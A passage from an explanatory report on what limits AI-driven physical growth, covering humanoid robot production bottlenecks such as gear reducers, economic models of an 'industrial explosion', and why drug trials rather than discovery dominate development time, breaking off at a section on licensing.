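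Denain and Rivière use RoboFab, a 70,000-square-foot humanoid factory owned by the American company Agility, to estimate how much factory space robot production needs. RoboFab makes at most 500 robots a year now, but Agility's target is 10,000. They assume that it eventually reaches 60% of that target, in which case making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet, or some 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. About 40,000 people could build the factories, and another 40,000 to 120,000 would run them. That is a small workforce for such a large industry, since American data-centre builders alone may be short of 288,000 workers in 2027. Building the factories would therefore delay a robot boom by six months to two years, but probably wouldn't limit its eventual size.

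### The part that runs out first

An electric motor spins fast but has little turning force, or torque, while a robot's hip has to move slowly and lift a heavy leg. A reducer is a set of gears between the motor and the joint that trades speed for torque. With a 50-to-1 reducer, a motor turning 3,000 times a minute drives the joint at 60 turns a minute, with up to 50 times the torque. A humanoid has 20 to 40 reducers, of three main types:

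| Type of reducer | Where a humanoid uses it | World output per year | Number per humanoid | Humanoids this could supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planetary | Thighs and other load-bearing joints | 3 million | 6 | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal | Elbows | 2 million | 4 | 500,000 |
| Strain wave | Wrists and fingers | 12 million | 12 | 1 million |

Present reducer supply therefore caps humanoid production at about 500,000 a year, some 30 times the 2025 figure. The real cap is lower, because building that many would take the entire world supply of reducers, and other industries need them too. If humanoid output kept doubling every six months and reducer output didn't grow, humanoid makers would reach the cap in 2028. Torque sensors and the encoders that measure a joint's position would run short next, both at about 1.25 million humanoids a year. Cameras, batteries and bearings are plentiful.

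More dexterous hands could make the shortage worse. Each hand on Tesla's latest Optimus robot has about 50 motorised joints, and if other companies copied the design, the number of reducers per robot could at least triple. But warehouse work doesn't need such hands, and better software has often let simple grippers do precise work.

Reducer production should be easier to scale up than memory chip production because reducers need an accuracy of micrometres rather than nanometres and don't need cleanrooms. Denain and Rivière expect existing expansion plans to double reducer output by 2028 and quadruple it by 2030. They think a 10- to 30-fold increase is plausible if demand surges, but this is an untested judgement about how suppliers would respond.

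### Fighter planes, tanks and rubber

Denain and Rivière looked at wars to see how quickly production can grow when demand suddenly jumps. The table shows how many times larger output became each year, before and after the jump.

| Product | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| American fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 |
| American tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 |
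| American synthetic rubber, Second World War | 1.0 | 4.65 |
| Small piloted drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 |
| American and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | 1.0 | 1.7 |

In the cases Denain and Rivière find most comparable, the annual multiple (one year's output divided by the previous year's) rose by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2. Output of four-legged robots now grows about 2.3-fold a year, so a similar rise would bring the multiple to between 3.2 and 5. Denain and Rivière estimate that output would then double roughly every five to eight months.

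It is unclear whether wartime production overstates or understates how fast robots could be built. Robot companies lack the power governments had to order car factories to build tanks. But a robot that could replace most manual workers would be worth far more to its maker than a tank contract, so companies might try harder and spend more.

Denain and Rivière then imagine that demand for robots jumps at the end of 2027, when humanoid output has reached about 200,000 a year. If output grew at wartime rates, it would reach 10 to 30 million a year by the end of 2030. When they count factories and reducers, their range is lower. They consider 1.5 to 3 million clearly achievable and 5 to 10 million plausible, while more than 15 million would need unusual luck and robots with simple hands. The lower range deserves more weight because it accounts for the scarce parts, although its upper half depends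 on the untested 10- to 30-fold rise in reducer output.

Ten million humanoids working round the clock at human speed could do the work of about 40 million people. Billions of people do physical work, so even under the optimistic estimates for 2030, robots would do only a small part of it.

Denain and Rivière leave out robots that help build more robots and AI that manages the expansion better than people would, both of which could make growth much faster. They expect robots building robots to matter only after companies have deployed many capable robots. They also don't forecast whether demand will jump, which depends on what robots can do.

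### Fitting brackets and screwing in light bulbs

Robots already do a lot of work in places that people have designed around them. Amazon has deployed more than a million, though most have little autonomy, according to *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026). Some newer machines are more autonomous. Amazon's Vulcan arm picks and stows items as different as books and bags of sweets at close to human speed, and Boston Dynamics' Stretch unloads heavy boxes from containers. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that such systems succeed more than 99% of the time.

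Results were much weaker for assembly. The closest anyone had come to a robot that assembles IKEA furniture was a robot in Berkeley that held planks in place while a person drove all the screws. Robots were typically three to ten times slower than people. Working 20 hours a day can make up for much of that, so Rivière and Denain consider speed a smaller problem than *transfer*, the ability to handle objects and places that a robot has not trained on. Most demonstrations used a robot trained for one task in one setting. That can be enough in a warehouse but not on a building site, where the surroundings change every day.

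Car and electronics factories have since provided better evidence. In November 2026 Google DeepMind announced a new robot-control model in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026). In a trial on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, a humanoid robot called Apollo 2 used the model to pick loose metal brackets out of bins and arrange them in the order the line needed. It succeeded 96% of the time. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 notes that Google DeepMind did not give the number of attempts, how long each took or the speed of the line (*DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5*, 2026). If the 96% applies to each bracket, a set of ten would be entirely right only about two-thirds of the time, so a person would still have to check the sets.

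Companies have reported higher success rates elsewhere. The Robot Beat reports that four AgiBot robots worked an eight-hour shift on a tablet-computer line in China with a 99.9% success rate, and that the company broadcast the whole shift live. The battery maker CATL claims that its humanoids plug connectors into battery packs with 99% reliability at human speed. This is impressive because the connectors hang on flexible cables, which are hard for robots to handle. A new battery company might therefore get robots for some production work years before it could get one to wire the building.

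Robots have improved quickly but unevenly. With the previous Google DeepMind model, a robot hand could unscrew a light bulb 92% of the time but screw one in only 36%, according to Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*. On some other tasks, the new model did much better than its baseline, raising the success rate from 0% to 93% for closing a toolbox and from 0% to 52% for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan, according to the Chinese technology outlet 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026).

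### An economy that copies itself

Denain and Rivière leave out the situation in which AI and robots do all the work, including making more robots. Binder calculates in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that the physical output of such an economy could double about once a year.

He uses an *input-output table*, an official record of what each industry buys from every other industry. The column for battery makers, for example, shows how many cents' worth of copper, electricity and trucking go into each dollar's worth of batteries. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. In 1945 he used it to predict how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and his prediction was accurate to within a couple of percentage points. The latest detailed American table covers about 400 industries and dates from 2017. Companion tables list the buildings and equipment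 each industry owns.

The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the fastest rate at which an economy like this can expand. *Von Neumann's growth model* (2012) states the problem as finding the largest factor by which the total output of every good can exceed the total input. In Binder's version, if people consume nothing, each good has to satisfy

output = amount used up in production + replacements for worn-out equipment + g × equipment in use.

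Here g is the growth rate. Adding equipment at that rate uses up the goods it is made from, so a higher g leaves less of each good to spare. The method finds the mix of industries that allows the highest g.

An imaginary economy shows how this works. It has 1,000 identical machines, divided between a steel mill and a workshop. In a year, a machine in the mill makes 20 tonnes of steel, and a machine in the workshop builds two new machines, using 10 tonnes of steel for each. A tenth of all the machines wear out every year.

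The economy grows fastest when its 1,000 machines are split evenly between the mill and the workshop. The mill then makes 10,000 tonnes of steel, exactly enough for the 1,000 new machines that the workshop can build. With 700 machines in the mill and 300 in the workshop, the workshop can build only 600, and with the split reversed, there is only enough steel for 600. Under the even split, 100 old machines wear out over the year, which leaves 1,900, an increase of 90%. At that rate the economy doubles in about 13 months.

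Adding robots to run the machines makes little difference to how fast the economy grows. If each machine needs a robot that takes a tenth as much steel and workshop time to build as the machine itself, the economy can build 909 machines with robots, and it doubles in about 14 months.

But if every machine needs a human operator and there are only 1,000 operators, any machines beyond 1,000 stand idle, so the economy builds only the 100 replacements it needs each year. That takes 100 machines, and the other 900 can make shoes and furniture. Binder thinks real economies grow slowly for much the same reason. People consume about four fifths of what the American economy produces, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment.

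### From one year to three

Binder's technical series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, repeats the calculation with real data and adds complications one at a time. Its growth rates give these doubling times, in years:

| Each row keeps the complications above it | Plants run as they do now | Plants run round the clock |
|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Robots and computer chips cost money | 1.2 | 0.9 |
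| Mining and energy cost more | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Equipment and buildings take time to start working | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| People consume part of the output | 3.0 | 2.2 |

The headline doubling time of about a year fits the first four rows, in which the economy reinvests everything it makes. Allowing for consumption raises it to two or three years. Even a three-year doubling time would mean extraordinary growth of 26% a year.

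The result isn't specific to the United States. A coarser calculation for 18 rich countries, which assumes that labour is free and plants run as they do now, gives doubling times of 1.0 to 1.8 years, excluding Britain and Ireland, whose data are unreliable. Binder found no reliable data for China.

These speeds assume an economy that already makes the right mix of goods. In the fastest-growing mix, machinery makes up 17% of output, compared with 1% in the United States today, and construction nearly 20%, compared with 5%. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* models the transition to this mix. It estimates that even if AI could do every job tomorrow, electricity production would take four to five years to double under the most plausible assumptions. If half of output is reinvested and new equipment takes half a year to start working, the second doubling takes only another 2.3 years.

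To double in four years, electricity production has to grow by 19% a year, but the American grid has been growing by about 2%. The model's robot numbers are more plausible. The number of robots passes 20 million around the fourth year, which is roughly in line with Denain and Rivière's estimate that manufacturers could make 5 to 10 million a year three years into a surge.

All of this measures physical output, not GDP. If the economy makes ten times as much steel and the price falls by 90%, people spend the same amount on steel as before.

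### Testing the assumptions

The calculation matters only if AI can control any machine. Binder expects that an AI that can do every remote job will also be able to do this, because it will already have mastered planning, spatial reasoning and real-time control. He also thinks the hardware is good enough. People have handled radioactive material with remote-controlled arms since the 1940s, and amputees have farmed and welded with a simple two-part hook. The light-bulb results support this view of the hardware, since a hand that sometimes screws in a bulb is physically able to do it.

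Control is also still a problem. General-purpose language models already run robot arms, fly drones and program robot dogs, as Binder points out, and hobbyists have wired them into homemade robots. This suggests that general ability carries over to physical work. But strong reasoning doesn't yet guarantee physical skill. AI has begun to produce original proofs on long-standing open problems in mathematics, while Google DeepMind's newest robot model still fails about half the time with a dustpan. Training for a particular job can help close the gap. According to *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* (宋, 2026), the chief executive of Apptronik, which makes Apollo 2, said that a few weeks of extra training had brought large gains and that performance fell little on the real production line. A few weeks of training per task is practical for a car factory that repeats the task all year, but not for a builder whose tasks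 keep changing.

If robots become able to do human work, their price is unlikely to deter buyers. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot replacing labour at $30 an hour round the clock would pay for itself in six weeks. A robot working at a quarter of human speed would still be a very good investment, paying for itself in about 24 weeks.

Using 2017 production methods probably makes the estimate too cautious. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* assumes companies can choose methods that suit cheap robot labour, and finds doubling times of four to eight months. Factories would no longer need offices or staff canteens, and could return to some older methods. A 1947 steel mill with fifty workers used less equipment per tonne of steel than a modern one with five, which is an advantage when workers are cheap and machines are scarce. Binder calls this part a grab bag of effects, each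 with its own uncertainties, so it is much weaker evidence than the one-year estimate.

Construction delays slow growth but don't stop it. In the two-industry example, if new machines take an extra year to start working, growth falls from 90% a year to 55%, and the doubling time rises from 13 months to 19. In the real data, with plants running round the clock, a two-year delay between spending money on buildings and using them for production raises the doubling time from about 11 months to 17. Builders spend the money gradually, so an average delay of two years corresponds to about four years of construction.

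But these figures cover only the time needed to make and install things. The later, more detailed estimates of the delays exclude order backlogs for turbines and transformers and assume that AI eliminates regulatory delays. Backlogs and regulation are two of the main reasons American power plants take so long today. More turbine factories would shorten the backlog but wouldn't overcome local opposition to a power plant. Binder accepts that regulation would slow growth but doubts that it could stop growth, because places that allowed the robots would soon outproduce those that didn't.

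The assumption of high reinvestment is also a guess about politics. One reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* asked who would buy a car every other day. Another replied that governments might build factories for an arms race, whether or not consumers wanted more goods. Binder likewise expects competition between companies and countries to keep reinvestment high. In his example, two countries start out equal, and both can grow at a rate of 0.8 a year (a doubling time of ten months) if they reinvest everything. If one does so and the other reinvests only half, the second has half as much production as the first after two years. Without such a race, people might well prefer more houses and holidays to more steel mills. Binder estimates that an economy reinvesting half its output would double every 20 months.

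Ores seem unlikely to be a serious limit. Mining accounts for only about 1% of output, so even large increases in its costs have little effect. Copper is the hardest case. The average grade of mined ore has fallen from about 2% copper in 1900 to 0.5% today. As the economy doubles a few times, each tonne of copper might need two to three times as much mining equipment. Aluminium could replace much of the copper, since it is plentiful and already used in most overhead power lines.

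Energy is a bigger problem. Building the equipment for an economy four times today's size would use up most of the world's oil. Coal would last much longer, but burning that much would be disastrous for the climate. Binder therefore also models an economy that runs on fossil-free electricity. With plants running round the clock, and not counting construction delays, this economy doubles in about 17 months on nuclear power and 18 months on solar power with four-hour batteries. A reader objected that four hours of storage is far too little for a reliable supply, and Binder agreed, so the solar figure is too optimistic.

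The tables can also hide a shortage of a single part, because each row averages over many products. Readers suggested that advanced chips might be a bottleneck for everything else. Binder was sceptical, but admitted that he hadn't looked at chips in detail and that the tables might conceal the problem by including chips in a larger industry. They could also conceal a shortage of reducers, which are a tiny part of the machinery industry but limit how many humanoids can be built.

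A forum user who shared an interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), thought his work showed that an industrial explosion is possible but gave very little indication of how likely it is. That seems right. The figures on how much equipment it takes to make more equipment are the best-supported part of the argument because they come from government surveys. Binder acknowledges that the arrival of AI that can run all this equipment is a forecast about technology.

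### Workers with an AI in their ear

Output could start rising before robots are ready. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar describe as a rough research note, divides this growth into three stages. First, AI directs human workers. Then robots take over the physical work and build more robots. Finally, microscopic machines do the building, and their numbers might double in days or weeks.

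Davidson and Hadshar's speed for the last stage is a guess based on how fast living things reproduce. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days, and rats in about six weeks. Nobody knows whether people could build machines that copy themselves as quickly and also produce everything a modern economy needs.

Davidson and Hadshar use two methods to estimate a doubling time of about a year for the robot stage. The first starts from American manufacturers, which in 2022 added value equal to about half the value of their buildings and equipment. This suggests that the equipment could reproduce itself in two years, and they guess that very capable AI managers would make the process two to four times faster. The second method starts from a $100,000 robot that does $240,000 worth of work a year and so pays for itself in five months. They lengthen this to between one and two years because robot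 makers would have to build new factories, then shorten it again because AI would make design and management cheaper.

Both results are close to Binder's, but they add little independent support. Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder and a colleague with suggesting the first method, and they put less weight on the second. They also conclude that doubling would likely take "a few years" in the real world. The most recent doubling of the world's stock of robots took six years.

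The first stage matters most for the next few years, because it needs no new robots. A worker might wear a phone with a camera and a microphone, so that an AI could watch the work and give advice on each step. It could also plan deliveries and coordinate hundreds of people on a site. Forethought estimates that this could raise physical output about tenfold:

| Source of the gain | Increase in output |
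|---|---|
| More productive workers | 2-fold |
| Better-run companies | 3-fold |
| Office workers moving to manual jobs | 2-fold |
| Total, rounded | 10-fold |

A forum version of *The Industrial Explosion* adds that it could happen "within a few years".

Some data supports the first two figures, but none supports the doubling from office workers. The best workers in a company produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average, and the best companies are about three times as productive as the average. But a company may be ahead because of its location or its newer machines, and AI advice can't give other companies those advantages. Binder's more cautious series uses data in which one of the best plants in an industry produces about 50% more than the average plant from the same inputs, and it assumes that AI could close only about a third of the differences between plants.

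Multiplying the three figures also assumes that the supply of machines and materials keeps up. Twice as many people in a factory can't make twice as much if every machine is already in use. They could run more night shifts, but in Binder's tables, running plants round the clock raises the growth rate by only about 40%. Making ten times as much would probably take several times as many machines. To add those within a few years, human workers would have to build machines almost as fast as in Binder's fully automated case.

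A smaller gain is more plausible and would still help the battery company. If AI guidance helped apprentices do more of the wiring correctly, one licensed electrician could supervise more of them, provided licensing rules allowed it.

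## In new medicines, is the delay due to science, trials or regulators?

A new drug needs far less steel and fewer electricians than a battery factory, yet usually takes longer to reach customers. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) cites figures showing that developing a drug can take up to 15 years and cost $2.6 billion. AI has already made the design stage much quicker, so drug development shows what happens when thinking speeds up but most other steps don't. By October 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*.

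### From an idea to a pharmacy

Researchers start by choosing a *target*, usually a protein involved in the disease. They then design a molecule that changes what the protein does, test it in cells and animals, and give it to people in three phases of trials.

| Stage | Main question | Typical size and length | Share of drugs that move on | Mainly thinking? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Which target and which molecule? | 2.5 to 4 years | | Mostly, with laboratory tests |
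| Animal tests and preparation | Is it safe enough to try in people? | Often a year or more | | Partly |
| Phase 1 | Is it safe, and at what dose? | 20 to 100 people, several months | 70% | No |
| Phase 2 | Does it seem to work? | Up to several hundred patients, several months to 2 years | 33% | No |
| Phase 3 | Does it work better than the alternative? | 300 to 3,000 patients, 1 to 4 years | 25% to 30% | No |
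| Regulatory review | Do the benefits outweigh the risks? | Usually 6 to 12 months | Most | Yes |

Multiplying the FDA's success rates for the three phases gives about a one in 16 chance that a drug entering Phase 1 gets through all three. Cancer drugs succeed less often, at a rate below 5%, and their trials take 10.8 years on average and cost $671 million, including failures and the cost of capital, according to *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*.

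Trials are expensive partly because they take so much organising. The investor Bijan Salehizadeh told Primack and Rychlewski (*AI is not yet driving drug development*, 2026) that AI would probably help with statistics and with writing documents for the FDA. He didn't expect it to help much with opening hundreds of trial sites, negotiating with each one and finding patients.

In the journal BMJ Open in 2020, Thomas Moore and colleagues estimated a median cost of about $41,000 per patient for more than 200 late-stage trials of drugs that the FDA approved between 2015 and 2017. Some writers, citing the medical news outlet STAT, claim that the cost of trials has risen from $10,000 to $500,000 per patient, but the higher figure is far from typical. Costs also differ enormously between diseases, so a comparison across decades means little unless it covers the same kind of trial.

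### Rentosertib

Rentosertib, from Insilico Medicine, is the AI-designed drug with the best-documented history. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that gradually scars the lungs and typically kills patients within two to four years of diagnosis. Existing drugs slow the scarring but don't reverse it.

*A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren, Aliper and colleagues, 2024) describes how Insilico found the drug. The company's software ranked possible targets using gene activity in patients' tissue, networks of interacting proteins, and the text of papers and grant applications. The researchers tested the ranking method by training it on data from before a certain date and checking whether it picked out proteins that drug companies later became interested in. For lung fibrosis, the top candidate was a protein called TNIK, which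 nobody had studied as a target for this disease. A second program then designed molecules to block it. Chemists made some of these, found that the early ones broke down too quickly in the liver and dissolved poorly, and improved them. It took about 18 months to get from choosing the target to choosing the drug.

After a Phase 1 trial in 78 healthy people, Insilico ran a small Phase 2 trial (Phase 2a) at 22 sites in China, mainly to check safety. Xu, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*, report that 71 patients took one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks. Of the patients who took the highest daily dose all at once, 83% had side effects, compared with 71% of those on the placebo. Some patients stopped treatment because of liver damage or diarrhoea.

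The lung results were encouraging but uncertain. The amount of air patients could breathe out after a full breath rose by an average of 98 millilitres in the 18 patients who took 60 milligrams once a day, and fell by 20 in the 17 on the placebo. A rough calculation from the published error margins puts the true difference between these groups between about −10 and 250 millilitres, so chance could still explain the observed difference. AJMC described the quality-of-life results as "largely inconclusive".

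More analysis of the same 71 patients can't remove this uncertainty. Error margins shrink with the square root of the number of patients, so halving the margins takes four times as many patients. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced that the Phase 3 trial will have 320 patients and last 52 weeks. If half take the drug, each group will be about nine times as large as in the earlier trial. The error margins should then be about a third as wide, if patients vary as much as before.

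### If discovery took no time

*Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (Proffitt, 2026) quotes Insilico's chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, as saying that once a company has a drug to test, "you're moving with the speed of traffic." The table combines the dates so far with the company's projections, which assume the Phase 3 trial succeeds. The early dates are approximate.

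| Step | Dates | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the target and designing the drug | End of 2019 to mid-2021 | 18 |
| Animal tests and preparation | Mid-2021 to mid-2022 | 12 |
| Phase 1 and preparation for Phase 2a | Mid-2022 to June 2023 | 12 |
| Phase 2a | June 2023 to August 2024 | 14 |
| Gap before Phase 3 | August 2024 to September 2026 | 25 |
| Recruiting Phase 3 patients | September 2026 to November 2028 | 26 |
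| Treating the last patients and getting initial results | November 2028 to December 2029 | 13 |
| Preparing the application | December 2029 to March 2030 | 3 |
| Regulatory review | March to September 2030 | 6 |
| **Total** | | **129** |

If discovery had taken no time, rentosertib would arrive 18 months sooner, in March 2029 instead of September 2030, and the whole project would be 14% shorter. Without AI, a conventional four-year discovery stage would have brought the total to 159 months, and removing that stage would have cut it by 30%. Insilico has therefore already saved most of the time that faster discovery can save.

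Recruiting patients takes much longer than discovery did. Phase 2a recruitment took nine months, according to *AI Meets IPF*, an article by Insilico's researchers, which brings the total for the two trials to 35 months. Waiting to see how each patient responds adds about 15 months, with 12 weeks in one trial and 52 in the other. Manufacturing doesn't appear as a separate delay because companies can make pills for a few hundred patients while they prepare the trial.

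Insilico expects to need about 50 sites for the Phase 3 trial. At the planned pace, each site will find one suitable patient every four months. With 100 sites recruiting equally well, the company would finish 13 months sooner, almost as much time as it would save if discovery took no time at all. Finding that many sites may be hard, because the disease is fairly rare and each site needs lung specialists who have time for the trial. Nearby hospitals may also be looking for the same patients.

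Slow recruitment is a problem across the industry. Roland (2026) reports in *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* that development took as long in 2025 as at any point in the past decade. Roland attributes this to longer trials, due largely to recruitment, and longer gaps between trials. Rentosertib's 25-month gap before Phase 3 fits this pattern. Companies spend such gaps analysing results, raising money and agreeing on the design of the next trial. AI could speed up some of this work, but not an investor's decision to wait for more evidence.

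AI can also speed up the paperwork. Merck says that AI cut the work on the first draft of a trial report from 180 hours to 80, and Novo Nordisk says that some trial documents now take ten minutes instead of more than ten weeks. *Faster but Not Truer, Part 2* points out that all these figures came from companies that use or sell the tools, and that nobody has independently replicated them. Even if the figures are right, the saving is limited, because a finished report normally takes only 83 days after the trial data are final. Removing all three months between rentosertib's results and its application would shorten the project by only 2%.

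The formal review takes six months, or about 5% of the total, but regulators also influence how many patients a trial needs, how long it lasts and whether a company can skip a step. Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF* reported that Insilico is going directly to Phase 3 in China without the larger Phase 2b trial that often comes first. Skipping that trial may well save more time than AI saved in discovery, but it means starting a year-long trial on evidence from a few dozen patients.

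Regulators are responsible for only part of the time that trials take, though. Even if the law required no trials, doctors would still not know whether rentosertib helps people or damages their livers. Finding that out causes most of the delay, and regulators can mainly change how certain companies must be before they sell the drug.

### Do AI-designed drugs succeed more often?

Choosing drugs that work matters more than saving 18 months, since most drugs fail. The best-known count comes from a 2024 study in which Jayatunga and colleagues examined drugs from more than 100 companies built around AI. Of the drugs with results, 21 of 24 passed Phase 1 and 4 of 10 passed Phase 2, according to *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine*.

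*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* explains this difference. Phase 1 mainly tests whether the molecule is safe and how the body absorbs it and breaks it down. Phase 2 tests whether acting on the molecule's target helps patients. AI seems to be good at designing molecules that are safe and that the body handles well, but there is little sign yet that it picks targets better than people do.

These samples are very small. Four successes out of ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 12% to 74%, so AI-designed drugs could be much better or much worse than others in Phase 2. For Phase 1, the range is 68% to 97%, which is above the historical rates of 40% to 65% that some researchers use but includes the FDA's 70%.

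The samples are also selective. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* notes that companies use the label "AI-discovered" loosely and that many of the results come from their own announcements. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites Andreas Bender and colleagues, who argue that most AI programmes work on familiar targets with familiar chemistry. Such drugs are less likely to cause unexpected harm in Phase 1, whether or not AI designed them.

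Newer data from the research company IQVIA avoid some of these problems. Its analysts checked that AI had been involved and compared small companies' AI drugs with other drugs from similar companies. Over the latest three years, 75% of the AI drugs passed Phase 1, substantially more than the others. In Phase 2, the two groups did about equally well. Roland, who directs research at IQVIA, warns that the group of AI drugs is still relatively small, and success rates across the industry haven't changed.

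Verge Genomics used AI to identify a drug for the nerve disease ALS, but the drug didn't get beyond an early trial, as Bilodeau reports. Recursion's REC-994 showed limited efficacy, and Exscientia stopped work on a cancer drug after a competitor's data suggested that the approach wouldn't work, according to *AI in Drug Discovery*. Schrödinger halted another drug after two deaths linked to the treatment, IntuitionLabs notes. The candidate closest to approval is zasocitinib, and the FDA should decide on it in early 2027. Whether it counts as an AI drug is disputed, because its discoverers combined machine learning with physics-based simulations.

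If AI raised the Phase 1 success rate from 50% to 85% and the Phase 2 rate stayed at 40%, 34 of every 100 new drugs would get through both phases instead of 20. But companies would have to run 85 Phase 2 trials instead of 50, and 51 of them would fail instead of 30. ProMarket reports that the Boston Consulting Group, where the 2024 study originated, considers the net effect positive but modest.

Cheaper drug design could make the crowding worse. Pearlman (2026), in *The Power of the Gatekeeper*, compares Phase 2 to a slow toll booth fed by seven lanes of traffic, and discusses a similar argument by the biotech investor Bruce Booth. Cowen makes the same point about drug approval, but here the queue forms earlier, before the regulator sees an application.

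### What the Covid-19 vaccines changed

The Covid-19 vaccines were nearly an experiment in relaxing the other limits. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome on 11 January 2020. Two days later, the American company Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health settled on a vaccine design. The vaccine was in use before the end of the year.

| Date in 2020 | Step |
|---|---|
| 13 January | Researchers finalise the design |
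| 7 February | Moderna finishes the first batch for trials |
| 16 March | The first volunteer gets a dose |
| 27 July | Phase 3 starts |
| 22 October | Moderna finishes recruiting 30,000 volunteers |
| 16 November | First Phase 3 results |
| 18 December | The FDA authorises emergency use |

Designing the vaccine took two days, less than 1% of the 11 months, so an AI that had done it in a second would have saved only those two days. The two-day figure is a little misleading, because researchers had already spent years studying related coronaviruses and the mRNA technique that the vaccine uses. They knew which protein to target and how to hold it in the right shape.

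Government funding and overlapping stages saved much more time. The American government committed about $2.5 billion to developing Moderna's vaccine and buying the first 100 million doses. This let Moderna prepare for each phase before the previous one had finished, and build up production before anyone knew whether the vaccine worked. If it had failed, the government would have paid for doses that nobody could use. Companies rarely take that risk with their own money, because most drugs fail.

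The FDA also moved quickly, authorizing Moderna's vaccine 18 days after the company applied. It used emergency rules that require less evidence than full approval, which followed in January 2022. It still required the large placebo-controlled trial and asked for about two months of safety data after the second dose.

That wait was hard to avoid, and so were the 28 days between the two doses. The researchers also had to wait for volunteers to catch the disease. The first analysis used 95 cases, 90 of them in the placebo group. These cases appeared within a few months because the virus was spreading fast. If the disease had been ten times rarer, the researchers would have needed roughly ten times as many volunteers or a much longer trial.

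Some of this would work for rentosertib. If Insilico had started Phase 3 as soon as Phase 2a ended, used twice as many sites and got a regulatory decision in one month, it would have saved about 43 months. That is more than twice what it would have saved if discovery had taken no time. But it would have had to pay for a large trial before analysing the small one. If every company did this, about two thirds of Phase 3 trials would be for drugs that would have failed Phase 2.

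The rest depended on the disease. Moderna recruited 30,000 healthy volunteers in three months, while Insilico expects to take more than two years to find 320 people with a rare disease, and then another year to see how their lungs change. Money and fast approval also can't make up for missing knowledge. After four decades of well-funded research, there is still no HIV vaccine.

### Could better predictions shorten the trials?

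Optimists reply that AI could eventually reduce the number of wasted trials by getting much better at choosing drug targets. By the FDA's figures, if the Phase 2 success rate doubled from 33% to 66%, companies would need to start testing eight drugs, not 16, for each one that succeeds. No single drug would arrive sooner, but patients would get about twice as many from the same number of Phase 1 trials.

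Trials could also be smaller. The number of patients a trial needs falls with the square of the drug's effect, so if AI could pick out patients in whom a drug works twice as well, a quarter as many would be enough. Another method is to predict how each patient would fare on a placebo, which removes some of the random variation. If r is the correlation between the predictions and what actually happens, the trial needs

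n × (1 − r²)

patients, where n is the number it would otherwise need. With r at 0.5, a trial of 320 patients could shrink to 240, and recruitment would take about six months less. The European Medicines Agency accepted a method of this kind, developed by the company Unlearn, in 2022.

Trials could be shorter if an early sign reliably predicted the later result. *AI Meets IPF* reports that in rentosertib's Phase 2a trial, blood levels of one protein linked to scarring fell most in the patients whose lungs improved most. If a blood test at 12 weeks could stand in for lung function at 52 weeks, the trial would end nine months sooner. But researchers can only find out whether it can by following enough patients for the full year. Insilico plans to collect protein data in Phase 3, so that trial could help shorten later ones.

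A lack of good data limits all these methods. Robert Nelsen, another investor who spoke to Primack and Rychlewski, expects AI to transform the industry once there is more data on cells and populations, and also wants regulatory reform. The chemist and writer Derek Lowe says much of the existing data is so messy that he doubts anyone knows how to clean it up for AI, or whether that is possible. Companies can buy computing power quickly, but they often have to run new experiments to get better biological data.

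Regulators have begun to accept AI as an aid in testing drugs. In 2025, the European agency and the FDA both approved an AI tool for use in trials, where it helps pathologists score liver biopsies. In draft guidance on using AI in applications, the FDA also asks companies for stronger evidence that a model is reliable when the model has more influence on a decision and a mistake would do more harm. Roland notes that Japan's drug regulator has appointed a chief AI officer.

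Regulators have gone furthest in replacing the tests that come before human trials. In 2022 the US Congress removed the legal requirement to test new drugs on animals, and in 2025 the FDA announced plans to replace some animal tests of antibody drugs with computer models and laboratory-grown tissue. That could shorten the year of preparation before Phase 1. Replacing Phase 3 would be much harder, because a model would have to predict both the benefit and the rare side effects of a drug that few people have taken. Insilico plans its trials with software that predicts their outcomes, but its Phase 3 trial still compares rentosertib with a placebo for a year.

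## Where else do licences, permits and liability hold things back?

A battery company faces different legal limits from a drug developer. It may need a licensed electrician to wire its factory, however good the AI's plans are. It needs permission to build the factory and to run it. If a cell catches fire in a customer's car, a court may order the company to pay for the damage.

Licences, permits and liability keep prices up in different ways. If an AI draws wiring plans for $1 but a licensed engineer has to spend two hours checking them at $100 an hour, the plans still cost $201. A new battery factory can't open without a permit, so existing battery makers have less reason to cut their prices. Liability adds the expected cost of mistakes to every sale. A one in 100,000 chance of causing $1 million of damage adds $10, which hardly matters for a car battery but would more than triple the price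 of a $4 service.

### Who may do the work

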